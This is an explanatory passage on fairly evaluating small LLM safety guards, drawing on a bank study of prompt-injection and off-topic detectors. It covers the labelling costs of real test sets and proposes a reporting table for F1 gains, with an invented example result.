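A fair comparison can still use prompts unlike those the guard will receive in deployment. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, trained small guards for two applications at the bank JPMorgan Chase and tested them only on real queries that people had labelled. One guard detects prompt injections sent to a search engine for financial reports, and the other detects off-topic questions to a customer-service chatbot.

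Real violations were scarce, so an LLM wrote all the harmful training examples. A second LLM tried to tell them from real queries, and its explanations helped improve the first LLM's instructions. Because all the harmless examples were real, a guard could do well in training just by recognising synthetic text. This shortcut would also raise its score on a synthetic test set, but not on a test set of real queries.

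The results were mixed. The prompt-injection guard had a macro-F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for a guard trained on simpler synthetic data. The off-topic guard reached 0.66, compared with 0.45, but its accuracy was only 0.76, slightly below the 0.77 from calling every query safe. A deployer would want to know this, and a test on synthetic queries might not have revealed it.

Building a test set from real data takes a lot of labelling because violations are rare. The off-topic test set has 154 safe queries and only 46 unsafe ones, so a recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Getting the margin below five points takes about 400 harmful items. If 3.4% of messages are harmful, as in OpenAI's sample, finding that many would require labelling about 12,000 random messages.

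To reduce the labeling work, one can label a sample of the messages that either guard flags and a smaller random sample of those that both pass, then weight each group by its share of the traffic. The second sample is needed to find harm that both guards miss.

### A reporting form

The form below covers what someone needs to check an F1 gain. Most of it fits in one table and a paragraph.

| Item | What to report | Reason |
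|---|---|---|
| Test set | Name, version, and the number of harmful and safe items scored | "ToxicChat" can mean 2,853 or 5,083 prompts, and F1 depends on the base rate |
| Labels | Who assigned them, how they became harmful or safe, and which class is positive | Counting "controversial" as safe instead of unsafe raises Qwen3Guard-8B by 14 points on ToxicChat |
| Overlap | Every dataset used for training, for style examples or to guide development | Training on a benchmark's own data can add more than most new methods do |
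| Setting | The threshold or mode, and the data used to choose it | Choosing it on the test set inflates F1 |
| Baselines | Who ran them, with which version, instructions and setting | Copied scores may come from different data or an unfavourable mode |
| Counts | TP, FP, FN and TN for both guards on each test set | Readers can calculate recall, FPR, any average, and the cost for their own traffic |
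| Gain | The difference in points, a 95% interval for it, and the number of training seeds | A small gain may be due to the choice of prompts or to one lucky training run |
| Outside tests | Results on unseen datasets, including real items with human labels | A gain on synthetic data may come from the generator's style |
| Predictions | A file with each item's identifier, label and both guards' scores | Others can correct labels, test for artefacts and try other thresholds |

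If space is short, the counts and the predictions file are the most useful, because readers can calculate many of the other figures from them. Developers who can't release the prompts can usually still release identifiers and scores.

Here is how a result might read, with invented figures:

> On 2,853 ToxicChat prompts (362 harmful), F1 rose from 75.8 to 78.7, a gain of 2.9 points (95% interval: 0.3 to 5.4). The new guard caught 290 harmful prompts, up from 270, and raised 85 false alarms, up from 80. We ran both guards ourselves and chose their thresholds on ToxicChat's training half. Neither guard was trained on ToxicChat. We trained the new guard once, so the interval doesn't include variation between seeds.
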